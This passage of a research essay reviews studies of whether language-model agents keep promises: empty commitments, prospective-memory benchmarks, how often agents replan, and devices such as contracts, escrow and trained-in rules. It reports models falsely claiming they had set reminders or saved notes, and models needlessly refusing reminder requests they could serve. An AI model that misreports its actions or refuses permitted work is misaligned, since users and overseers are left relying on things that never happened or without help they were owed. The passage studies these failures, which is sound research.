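| Changed preference | None of these experiments isolates it | Record a plan at the start, then ask again later with the same facts and payoffs |

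The lack of evidence on changed preferences matters because they are the cause of inconsistency that Strotz and the story of Ulysses are about. Bogdanov and colleagues did not ask their agents for a plan, so we can't tell whether a late claim reversed one. In the repeated games, the agents wrote plans but then read the other players' announcements before choosing. In the latitude experiment, contrary advice changed the models' beliefs rather than their preferences.

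Measuring how much a model discounts the future would not show whether it keeps to its choices. Suppose a model chose $60 today over $100 in two days, but $100 in twelve days over $60 in ten. These answers would fit hyperbolic discounting and suggest that the model could reverse its second choice when day 10 comes, but the experimenter would not have observed a reversal. By day 10, a real agent may have its earlier plan in its context, and seeing that plan may be enough to stop it from switching.

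A direct test would use separate calls for day 0 and day 10. Suppose that on day 0 the model plans to wait for the $100 in 95 of 100 runs. The experimenter then runs the day-10 call many times from each of those 95 plans, keeping the payoffs and all other facts the same. If the plan is hidden and the model takes the $60 in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent on day 0, the nearer date has probably changed its preference. If showing the plan cuts the 40 per cent to 15, the plan is preventing most of the reversals. The experimenter could also present the plan as another model's to test whether it matters whose plan it is.

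This design gives the model little strategic reason to deviate from its plan, since nobody else reads the plan or relies on it. To study promises, the experimenter would add a partner who acts on what the model says, and would ask the model privately what it intends to do before it speaks to the partner. If the model intended to keep its promise, learned nothing new and then broke it in most later runs, it would have changed its mind. A different remedy, such as a penalty that makes lying unprofitable, would be needed for a model that intended to break its promise all along.

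## Can a model promise something for a time when it is not running?

In the promise games, every model had a later call in which to keep its promise. A chatbot that outputs "I'll remind you tomorrow" may never get a later call. Unless the surrounding software can start one on its own, the chatbot won't run again until the user writes to it, and a user relying on a reminder has no reason to write.

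### The ability to keep a promise

In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, the philosophers Searle and Vanderveken (1985) analysed promises, orders, apologies and other acts that people perform by speaking. On their account, someone who makes a promise presupposes that they can keep it, so it is paradoxical to promise something while denying that one can do it. If the presupposition is false, the speaker has still made a promise, but a defective one. By contrast, someone with no authority in a church who says "I hereby excommunicate you" excommunicates nobody. A speaker also cannot promise that another person will do something, but can promise to see that it is done.

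Mendoza's *Reply to John Searle’s Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* sets out nine conditions that Searle gave in 1969. Ability is not a separate condition, because a sincere promiser intends to act and so must believe that the act is possible, though that belief can be wrong. The 1985 condition is easier to apply to a chatbot because it concerns the facts instead of the speaker's state of mind. We can check whether a reminder is possible without settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions.

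A user who reads a model's "I'll remind you tomorrow" may well not set an alarm, whether or not the words meet a philosopher's definition of a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing, and one might argue that a model makes no promises either.

### Empty commitments

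Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the ability condition into a test that software can apply to a single turn in *Empty Commitments*. A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control, and it may take several calls. A commitment is empty if the agent promises to do something after the turn but neither its tools nor the software that runs it can carry out the promise.

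Tang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure in an agent's promises. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a temporal failure if the agent will not be running tomorrow and cannot schedule anything. "I'll email you the summary" is a capability failure if the agent has no email tool. "A colleague will call you back" is an agentive failure if the agent has no way to pass work to a colleague. "Once you send the file, I'll review it" is not an empty promise, because the agent will run again when the user sends the file.

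They tested models in five setups, in which the same sentence has a different standing:

| What the agent has | Standing of "I'll remind you tomorrow" |
| --- | --- |
| No tools | Empty, because the agent will not be running |
| A clock, a calculator and document search | Empty, for the same reason |
| The same, plus a scheduler and a reminder tool | Possible, if the agent uses one of them |
| The basic tools, plus memory that lasts between conversations | Empty, because a saved note does not start a call |
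| The basic tools, plus tickets to human staff | Empty as worded, although a ticket could ask staff to send the reminder |

An agent that has the right tool must still anchor its promise by using the tool in the same turn. If it outputs "I'll remind you at 9 am" but sets no reminder, nothing will happen at 9 am, even though the agent could have kept the promise. Tang and colleagues call such a promise unanchored. Their test checks only that the agent used a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

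The same weights can therefore produce the same sentence in two deployments and make an empty commitment in only one of them. Anyone who knows the agent's tools can spot an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, but an experimenter has to run the later call to find out whether a model will break a promise it could keep.

### How often models make them

Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed. Empty commitments made up 37.2 per cent of all replies, and in another 8.7 per cent the model claimed to have done something it had not, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". In most of the remaining replies, the model said it could not help or explained how to get the result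 another way.

The failure rate was 14.8 per cent with a scheduler, 23.7 per cent with tickets and 28.8 per cent with memory. The model did not always use the tool it had. With memory available, it claimed in 10.4 per cent of replies to have saved something when it had not used the memory tool.

The models that failed most often without tools were the least likely to refuse needlessly when they had a scheduler. Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 failed in 59.7 and 50.2 per cent of replies without tools, but with a scheduler they refused about 3 and 1 per cent of the requests they could have served. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 failed less often without tools, in 38.2 and 35.5 per cent of replies, but with a scheduler they refused about 9 and 15 per cent of such requests. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures are consistent with each model having a general tendency to agree or decline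 that it adjusts too little for the tools it has.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies when it had no tools. When it had a scheduler, it used a suitable tool in 34.8 per cent of replies, and in many others it first asked a question, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. The test ended after one turn, so it could not show whether the model would have set the reminder once the user answered.

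GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the automated judge, so it graded its own replies. Two people checked a sample of 300 replies from the open-weight models. The judge and its accompanying rules caught 92 per cent of the failures these people found, but the people agreed with only 69 per cent of the failures it flagged. The typical error was to treat a refusal or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. Counting all such disagreements in the models' favour would lower the 45.9 per cent to 31.5 per cent. Nobody checked GPT-6.1 Sol's replies in the same way, so its 4.4 per cent is less certain.

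The rate also depends on what users ask for. Without tools, the open-weight models failed on 51.7 per cent of the requests that the researchers wrote from templates, 26.2 per cent of those adapted from voice commands and 12.0 per cent of those from customer support. These figures average over two roles, a general assistant and a support agent for a utility company. The models failed less often overall as support agents, but 27.3 per cent of their commitments in that role were empty promises that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3 per cent as general assistants.

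Empty commitments were rare in real conversations from 2023 and 2024, when few people asked chatbots to do anything later. Tang and colleagues estimated a rate of about 0.4 per 1,000 replies from models without tools, after allowing for the judge's false alarms.

### Three ways to reduce them

A developer can tell the model when it will run, instruct it how to behave, or check its replies before the user sees them. Tang and colleagues tried all three on the open-weight models. The changes below are in percentage points:

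| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Directive card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

For an agent without tools, the four-sentence statement of facts explained that the model ran only when the user sent a message, could not act in between, did not remember past conversations and could not contact anyone. The failure rate fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent, mostly because the models more often replied that they could not help. No refusal was needless, since the models could not have fulfilled any of the requests without tools. For an agent with a scheduler, the statement made almost no difference, perhaps because it described the agent's limits without instructing it to use the scheduler.

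The directive card instructed models to use the right tool immediately for anything the user wanted later, and never to promise a later action they had not scheduled. This removed most failures when models had no tools. When they had a scheduler, however, the card led them to decline many reminders they could have set, and they left just as large a share of their promises unanchored.

In the last remedy, when the automated checker found a failure in a reply, the model rewrote the reply to remove the false promise or claim. This reduced failures the most and caused few extra refusals when the agent had a scheduler, but needless refusals rose by 5.0 points when it had memory. The same checker flagged the replies and scored the rewritten ones, so part of the improvement may come from replies that pass the check without being better. Rewriting also never added a missing reminder, although the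 user learned that the agent had not set one and could set an alarm instead.

### When the agent runs again

Even if the agent does run later, because a scheduler starts it or because it is working through a long task, it has to act on its earlier intention at the right moment while busy with something else. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory and distinguish it from retrospective memory, which is recalling the past.

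*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of 81 deferred tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on events in the story. A few depend on a message or status page that the agent sees only if it checks. The options also include lures, and some tasks change or lapse during the week.

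The main score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of actions the agent took when they were due, FP is the number it took when they were not, and FN is the number it missed. An agent that did 50 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 100/(100 + 20 + 31), or 66 per cent. Acting at every opportunity would therefore score badly, as would hardly ever acting.

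Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. In the best setup, the agent could switch on a periodic nudge to check for changes, and the models averaged 65.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives that figure as GPT-5.4's score, but the detailed results give 79.1 per cent, the highest score of any run. Each model went through the same week once in each setup, so small differences between scores mean little.

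More reminders did not solve the problem. When the software nudged the agents every 30 minutes, they took 489 wrong actions, compared with 178 when they could choose whether to be nudged, and the average score fell to 57.8 per cent. Agents also often failed to look for information they needed. In the best setup, they completed 54.7 per cent of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0 per cent of those that required checking another hidden source. No setup completed more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day.

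An agent that misses a task may have lost the information or failed to use it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests for both failures on the same conversations to tell them apart. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. A good assistant would mention the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks, including some in which the user has already dealt with the risk and the assistant should say nothing.

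When the researchers asked directly about the earlier fact, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. When they didn't ask, it gave the needed reminder in more than 90 per cent of the shortest conversations but in fewer than 40 per cent of those with 100,000 tokens. The fact was still in its context, but the model often failed to connect it with the user's latest message.

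By 2026, newer models than GPT-4o did better at giving reminders. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 92.6 per cent of the needed reminders in conversations of 40,000 tokens when the user's last message contained no competing request. But when no reminder was needed, it correctly gave none only 39.8 per cent of the time. Part of its success may therefore have come from giving reminders too readily.

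Most of these tasks require more than keeping a promise, because the user never asked for a reminder and the assistant never offered one. When Zhang and colleagues had the user ask for one, GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks about keeping track of objects and settings rose from 57.4 to 100 per cent in short conversations, and from 31.5 to 80.6 per cent at 40,000 tokens. An explicit request makes it much easier for a model to recognise the right moment, but GPT-4.1 still missed about one in five of those moments in long conversations.

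### Stores of pending intentions

Many agents have memory software that searches old notes for text similar to the current situation, but this software can make prospective memory worse. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, tested DeepSeek-Chat on PM-Bench with six such systems. The model scored between 46.5 and 58.3 per cent with them, and 67.7 per cent when it had only the conversation.

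A note can resemble the current situation without calling for action. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Related events earlier in the day led two similarity-based systems to retrieve the plan and propose the call too soon. After the user cancelled the call, one of the systems proposed it again.

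Zhao and Wu instead keep a separate list of intentions, each with a trigger, an action and a status. An entry might read "Friday at 9 am; remind the user to pay the rent; pending". At each step, the model adds new intentions and notes any changes or cancellations. Ordinary code then compares times and sets aside entries that cannot be due. The model checks any hidden source it needs and chooses which actions to take, and the code marks those entries as done.

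With this list, DeepSeek-Chat's score rose from 67.7 to 82.9 per cent. A much smaller model, Gemma-E2B, went from 4.2 to 66.2 per cent, but it still missed 77.8 per cent of the tasks that had changed during the week. Zhao and Wu have not yet tested how much each part of the system contributes.

Bei and colleagues tested the parts of a similar system, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2 to 76.0 per cent. Some of that gain may come from feedback, since the system learned from the benchmark's scoring after each simulated day. When the system discarded pending intentions at every new event, the score fell by only 2.2 points, perhaps because the agent could still read about earlier events in its context. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the score fell by 8.5 points when the system read the most recent events instead of the events that led to each intention. False alarms rose for both models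 when the system stopped removing completed one-off tasks. So on this benchmark, checking whether each intention is due seems to help more than preserving intentions.

### Recording, retrieving and acting

For an agent to keep a promise in a later call, the call that makes the promise must leave a record of it. The software or the model must then retrieve that record at the right moment, and the later call must act on it. If these steps succeed 90, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, the agent will keep about 68 per cent of its promises. Most of the failures will come from recording or retrieval, though to the user they will look like broken promises.

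Re-deliberation, in which a call considers afresh whether the plan is still worth carrying out, arises only at the stage of acting on the record. A call that never receives the promise, or overlooks it in a long transcript, does not reconsider it. Retrieval can also take judgement. If the user asked the agent to share some slides once the boss approved them, a call may have to decide whether "looks good so far" counts as approval. This is a question about what the plan requires, which the call can answer without considering whether the plan is a good one.

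The reminder tool in Tang and colleagues' scheduler setup stores a message that the software delivers at the chosen time, so the model does not have to decide again whether to send it. Their scheduling tool instead starts a new call with an instruction, and the model could then conclude that the user would rather not be disturbed.

PM-Bench and TriggerBench provide little evidence about how models make such decisions, because an agent in these benchmarks loses nothing by doing a task when it is due. Keeping the hitchhiker's promise costs money. If a model that was reminded of the promise in town paid the driver $1 in nearly every run but usually refused to pay $100, forgetting could not explain the refusals.

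## How often should an agent reconsider its plan?

When a model call's context includes an earlier plan, the agent can follow it or reconsider what to do. Reconsidering may reveal that the plan no longer fits the facts, but it takes time and computation and can lead the agent to replace a good plan with a worse one. Computer scientists faced this trade-off decades before language models, when they built agents that had to act while their surroundings changed.

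### Bold and cautious agents

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an intention partly by when an agent may drop it. The agent pursues its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies. An agent that intends to review a partner's code could therefore stop if the partner deleted the code, but not merely because another task began to look more attractive. The definition does not specify how often the agent should check these conditions.

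*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents were tested in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

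Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* extended the experiment to a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. Her agents used a filter, which she had earlier proposed with Bratman and David Israel. The filter makes an agent ignore new options that conflict with its current plan, unless they look important enough to override it.

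Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. The advantage was small in slow worlds because few new options came up and agents had time to consider them. It shrank in very fast worlds because agents completed so few tasks that each missed opportunity mattered more. Kinny and Georgeff had found that cautious agents did better in fast worlds. The override may explain part of the difference between the two findings, since it let even a committed agent respond to the most important changes.

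In both experiments, thinking put agents at a disadvantage because their environment changed while they thought. Many language-model agents don't have this problem, because the software waits for the model's output before anything changes. If frequent replanning still harms such an agent, the harm must have another cause.

### Planning at every step, every few steps or never

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, set out the choice as a comparison:

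benefit = expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the old plan

cost = tokens + delay + noise

The agent should replan when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. One drawback is noise, the harm from changing plans too often. Noise is assumed to rise with the frequency of planning and fall with plan quality. Delay does no harm in the environments studied, because they pause while the model writes.

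They first prompted Llama-3.3-70B to plan at fixed intervals, without training it to do so. One environment was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. Over 100 runs at each setting, the averages were:

| How often the model planned | Score | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
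| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning at every fourth step, and lost most of the gain. The second environment was a graph of connected points, and the agent could see only the nearby ones. The agent that planned at every step went straight back to the point it had just left more often than any other agent. It also reached its target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

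Sampling could cause this dithering. Suppose two routes are equally good, and the model picks the left one in 60 per cent of its plans and the right one in 40 per cent. If it planned from scratch at every step, it would reverse its previous choice with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. Showing the model its current plan should reduce these reversals, since models tend to keep an answer already in their context, but the backtracking suggests that it does not eliminate them. Paglieri and colleagues also suspect that long plans draw the model's attention away from more important parts of the context.

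The best planning interval depended on the model and the task. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter when it planned more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph task when it planned once at the start or not at all. Its Crafter score fell markedly when it planned at every step, partly because it mixed up the tag for plans with the tags it had learned to use for its own reasoning. Telling models to plan only when necessary did not help, because they tended to plan either always or never.

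Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, found that more frequent planning was better. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a plan and revise its remaining steps after every action, then tested it with less frequent updates on BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions to find and move objects. Success was 68.24 per cent when the model updated its plan at every step, 62.57 per cent at every second step and 53.28 per cent at every fifth. The average number of steps rose from 15.8 with updates at every step to 24.5 with updates at every fifth. Some of the fall in success may reflect longer routes rather than failed tasks, because the paper's main results give the same 68.24 figure as an average of task completion and efficiency.

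The comparison also favours the replanning rate used in training. At the slower rates, the model had to follow plans several steps old, which its training had never required. A fairer test would train a separate copy of the model at each rate.

Paglieri and colleagues' training experiments show how much practice matters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B in Crafter by reinforcement learning alone, a version that could plan whenever it chose scored 0.210, while one that never planned scored 0.274. They then started again, first fine-tuning the model on example games with a plan every 2 to 12 steps. After reinforcement learning, this version scored 0.387, while a version fine-tuned on the same actions without the plans scored 0.298. The planning version narrowly beat the untrained 70B model's best score while writing 85 per cent fewer tokens. As training went on, it planned less often and wrote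 shorter plans.

### Acting on assumed facts

An agent that can't see everything must also decide how far ahead to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) studied this with a text game in which a model knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. The cautious agent planned using only what it had observed, so it moved to an unexplored room, looked around and extended its plan. The bold agent guessed the missing connections, wrote out the whole route and replanned only when a move failed. In some runs, the bold agent also received background statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of layouts.

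The three models they tested solved nearly every problem with either method when they wrote the plans themselves. Huang and colleagues' breakdown by route length implies these averages per problem:

| Agent | Failed attempts | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the statistics, the bold agent needed about 40 per cent fewer calls. It made about 1.8 fewer calls and about 1.5 more failed attempts per problem, so it was the better choice if the damage from a failure was equivalent to less than about 1.2 calls. Without the statistics, that threshold was about a fifth of a call. The call counts already include replanning after a failure.

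Huang and colleagues recommend boldness when prior information is reliable and mistakes do little harm, as when an agent clicks through a familiar website and can go back. They recommend caution for tasks like a laboratory protocol, where a wrong step may be irreversible. They also tested a hybrid agent that started bold and turned cautious after a set number of failures. When the models wrote the plans themselves, the hybrid failed less often than the purely bold agent and needed about as many calls.

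The 40 per cent saving is probably close to the most that such statistics can offer. Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems, so they were perfectly accurate, and models treated them almost as facts. The cautious agent never received them, so the saving reflects both having the statistics and committing to a full route. A cautious agent could have used the same statistics to choose which room to explore first, without committing to a full route.

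### Weighing the errors a check adds against those it catches

A simple model shows how the conflicting results could all be right. Suppose an agent reconsiders its plan every k steps. At each step, the plan stops working with probability d, and the agent's steps are then wasted until it notices. Each time the agent reconsiders a plan that has stopped working, it notices with probability c. Each time it reconsiders a plan that still works, it mistakenly abandons the plan with probability e, which wastes B steps.

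A plan breaks, on average, halfway between two checks, and each check that misses the problem adds another k wasted steps. The number of steps lost for each useful one is therefore roughly

L(k) = e·B/k + d·k·(1/c − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The loss is smallest when

k = √( e·B / (d·(1/c − 1/2)) )

Take B = 6 and c = 0.8. The table gives the steps lost per 100 useful ones in three illustrative cases:

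| Interval between checks | d = 2.5%, e = 5% | Faster change: d = 10%, e = 5% | Fewer errors: d = 2.5%, e = 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 31.9 | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 steps | 18.8 | 30.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 steps | 15.0 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| 16 steps | 31.9 | 121.9 | 30.2 |

In the first case, the agent does best to reconsider every four steps, as the untrained Llama did in Crafter. If plans break four times as often, the best interval falls to two steps. If training makes the model ten times less likely to abandon a sound plan, it should reconsider at every step, as Lu and colleagues' model did. Their method may have kept such errors rare by having the model revise the rest of an existing plan instead of starting again.

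Prior information affects d, since a plan based on guesses is more likely to fail than one based on accurate statistics. The second term depends on how much harm a failed act does. If a single wasted step can ruin a laboratory sample, that term should count for much more, and the agent should check more often.

A fixed timetable is also wasteful. A plan is far more likely to have broken after a surprising observation than after an ordinary step, so the agent should reconsider then, whatever the timetable. Huang and colleagues' bold agent replanned as soon as a move failed, whereas Lu and colleagues' model could keep an outdated plan for up to five steps. Replanning after failed moves may be one reason boldness did so little harm to success in the coin game. Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent learned to respond to surprises to some extent. According to a grading model, the agent replaced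 41 per cent of its plans for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, compared with 35 per cent before reinforcement learning.

Nobody else relied on the plans in these experiments. When an agent has made a promise, abandoning it by mistake also harms the partner, so B is larger and the best interval is longer. Repeated reconsideration is especially risky if a dropped promise can't be restored. If each of 20 calls reconsiders a promise and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping it, the promise has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of surviving. If only one call reconsiders it, the chance is 95 per cent. This is a practical argument for habitually not reconsidering, which Holton defended, provided that the agent still responds when something relevant changes.

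### Settling too early on an interpretation

An agent can commit to a belief as well as to a plan. A coding agent might decide early on that a bug is in the database, then interpret every later error message on that assumption. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call such a commitment premature if the agent makes it before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its path.

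One study looked for signs of settling inside Llama-3.1-70B. The model answered each of 100 questions ten times, searching for documents as it went, and the researchers measured how similar its internal activity was across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the activity was more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this relationship arose because the runs had retrieved similar documents, and it disappeared on the harder questions.

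The similarity measure did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 94 questions that could be analysed, the model nearly always answered 62 correctly, and on 21 it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same answer. Average similarity was 0.90 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Convergence across ten runs can therefore show that the model has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is correct.

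Mehta and Datta also told the model at the third step to commit to one strategy. This made it more consistent, with the length of its runs varying 28 per cent less than when they added an equal amount of neutral text. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 90.8 per cent with the instruction and 90.2 per cent with the neutral text. Without any added text it was 92.3 per cent.

To show that a model committed too early, an experimenter needs evidence that the model should have responded to and did not. The experimenter could let the model settle on an interpretation, introduce a document that contradicts it, and count how often the model revises it. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in a version of the coin game where the model described the map in a formal language and a separate program found the route. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes put a connection on the map because the statistics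 made it likely, even though it had already observed that the connection did not exist.

Commitment to a goal is useful only if the agent keeps revising its beliefs as it gets new evidence. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent drops a goal only when its beliefs change, so an agent that stops updating its beliefs may never drop a goal that it should. A coding agent that has promised to fix a bug by Friday can keep that promise while giving up its theory that the bug is in the database. If it holds on to the theory despite contrary evidence, it may still be rewriting the database on Friday when the bug is in another part of the program.

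## What can bind a model's later calls?

When a coding agent promises to fix a bug by Friday, the result depends on a later call, which may drop the promise. Precommitment devices for a language-model agent can act on the weights, the context or the world outside the model. They differ in what they fix, who can undo it and whether the other party can check it:

| Device | What it fixes | Who can undo it | Can the other party check it? |
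| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained-in rule | How likely the model is to act in a certain way | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model | Only by running the same weights many times |
| Standing instruction or note | The text that a later call reads | The operator, or the later call by ignoring it | Rarely, unless the operator reveals it |
| Contract | The price of breaking an agreement | The parties jointly, or a court that won't enforce it | Yes, though not whether the payer will have the money |
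| Escrow | Where the money is until a condition is met | The parties jointly, or a dishonest escrow agent | Yes, by asking the escrow agent |
| Mediator | The action, once an agent has delegated it | A mediator that breaks its own rules | Only if the rules are public and the mediator follows them |
| Published program | The response to every opposing program | Anyone who can swap the program before it runs | Yes, if it can understand the code |
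| Erased memory | What later calls can't know | Anyone who kept a copy | Hardly, without special hardware |

### Rules in the weights

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published set of rules that it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat some decisions as policies. Because people with very different aims may send the same message, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the response that would be best overall. Claude may then refuse a request that is harmless from nearly every sender if a rare exception could do enormous damage.

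Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about drug doses. An answer is worth one unit to each of 999 honest senders, but the other sender would use it to do 500 units of harm. Answering everyone gains a net 499 units, so it is better than refusing everyone. If the harm were 5,000 units, refusing everyone would be better.

An updateful model would reach the same answer as an updateless one. It would put the chance of a dangerous sender at one in 1,000 and compare an expected gain of 0.999 with an expected loss of 0.5. The two approaches give different answers only if the model's policy affects what people send. If Claude gave dosage advice to anyone who claimed to be a nurse, and people learned of this, more impostors would make the claim. Claude would miss this effect if it treated the current mix of senders as fixed on each call.

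The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these even when it meets or comes up with a seemingly compelling argument for crossing them. Claude can grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. This is close to the habit of not reconsidering that Holton defended. A simple calculation supports it. Suppose one in 10,000 arguments for crossing such a line is sound, and the model judges 99 per cent of arguments correctly. If it always acted on its judgement, it would cross the line for about 100 unsound arguments for every sound one.

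It is less clear whose commitment this is. The model did not adopt the rule in any call and cannot repeal it in one, whereas Anthropic can revise the document and train the next model differently. Schelling described a similar case in which a human bargainer can strengthen their position by sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change. In that case, the commitment belongs to the person who gave the instructions.

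A model can still make its own commitments during a call if training has given it a tendency to keep its promises. For example, it might promise on Monday to review code on Thursday. The model makes the promise in Monday's call, but keeping it depends on a tendency that came from the developer, much as a person may rely on an upbringing they didn't choose.

Publishing a rule doesn't prove that the model follows it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* treats the ability to commit as the ability to give others an accurate picture of one's future behaviour. Early writers on AI safety often imagined agents that would inspect each other's source code, but large neural networks are too opaque for that. Leskelä notes that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, even with a map of the connections between them.

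A partner with access to the model can run it instead of reading it, but must also know that the same weights will be in use when the promise must be kept. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, discussed cryptographic proofs that a computation was done as claimed. At the time, such proofs could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made those networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. A company could instead ask a trusted third party to vouch for its weights, but Sun and colleagues warned that the third party might take a bribe to lie.

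### Instructions and notes

A standing instruction, such as "never offer a discount above 10 per cent", reaches every call because the software puts it into every context, but the model still has to follow it each time. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested often dropped an answer they could see when given contrary advice, and a model can likewise stop following an instruction when a customer argues well.

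The operator can also rewrite the instruction between calls. Even when a shop's agent truthfully cites its 10 per cent discount limit, the customer can't see the instruction and has good reason to suspect that the shop would change it to save a sale. Schelling's house buyer has the same credibility problem before he makes his bet.

If the agent writes its own notes, a later call may be able to edit or delete them, including any line that forbids editing. To prevent this, the operator can store the notes in a file that the agent can add to but not alter. A later call could still ignore an old promise, but it couldn't hide the promise from the calls after it.

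Someone might also forge a note. The hitchhiker with the cleared transcript needed a record that a stranger could not have forged, such as a digitally signed receipt. But Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a language model would probably have to rely on an outside tool to check a cryptographic key. Whoever controls the tool could make a forged receipt look genuine.

### Locks and penalties

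For an agent with no memory between calls, a penalty can deter a later call only if that call's context mentions it, whereas a lock works either way. If a firm has agreed to pay $500 for a missed review, it will owe the $500 even if the context leaves out the agreement, but the penalty then can't influence what the model does.

Parfit's traveller could use a lock if they could reach a bank from the desert. They would put $100 in escrow, giving it to a third party to hold until an agreed condition is met. When the car reached town, the escrow agent would pay the driver. The call in town would have no decision to make, so the driver would be paid even if that call had no record of the promise or would have broken it.

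An operator can bind an agent's later calls by limiting its permissions. An agent that can't spend more than $100 a day will stay within that budget regardless of the reasoning in its later calls. The drawback, which Strotz saw in all precommitment, is that the limit still applies when breaking the plan would be right.

### Contracts and mediators compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several devices on the same models and games. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

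A contract can solve this game by making a defector pay the other player 2 points. A player who cooperates then ends up with 2 points whatever the other does, and a player who defects ends up with 1. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice.

A mediator solves the prisoner's dilemma by acting for the players. Suppose it publicly commits to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points, while refusing and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. So a player can safely delegate without trusting the other.

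Repeating the game can also support cooperation. In the experiment, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. If both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, steady cooperation earns a total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting at once earns 3 + 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 7. In the reputation version, players meet a new partner each round and see a record of that partner's recent games.

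Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The other three games were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may keep the returns, and a pricing game that rewards undercutting. For contracts, each model proposed one, all the players voted, and each player then chose whether to accept the winning contract. Mediators were proposed and voted on in the same way, and each player then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

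On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most:

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
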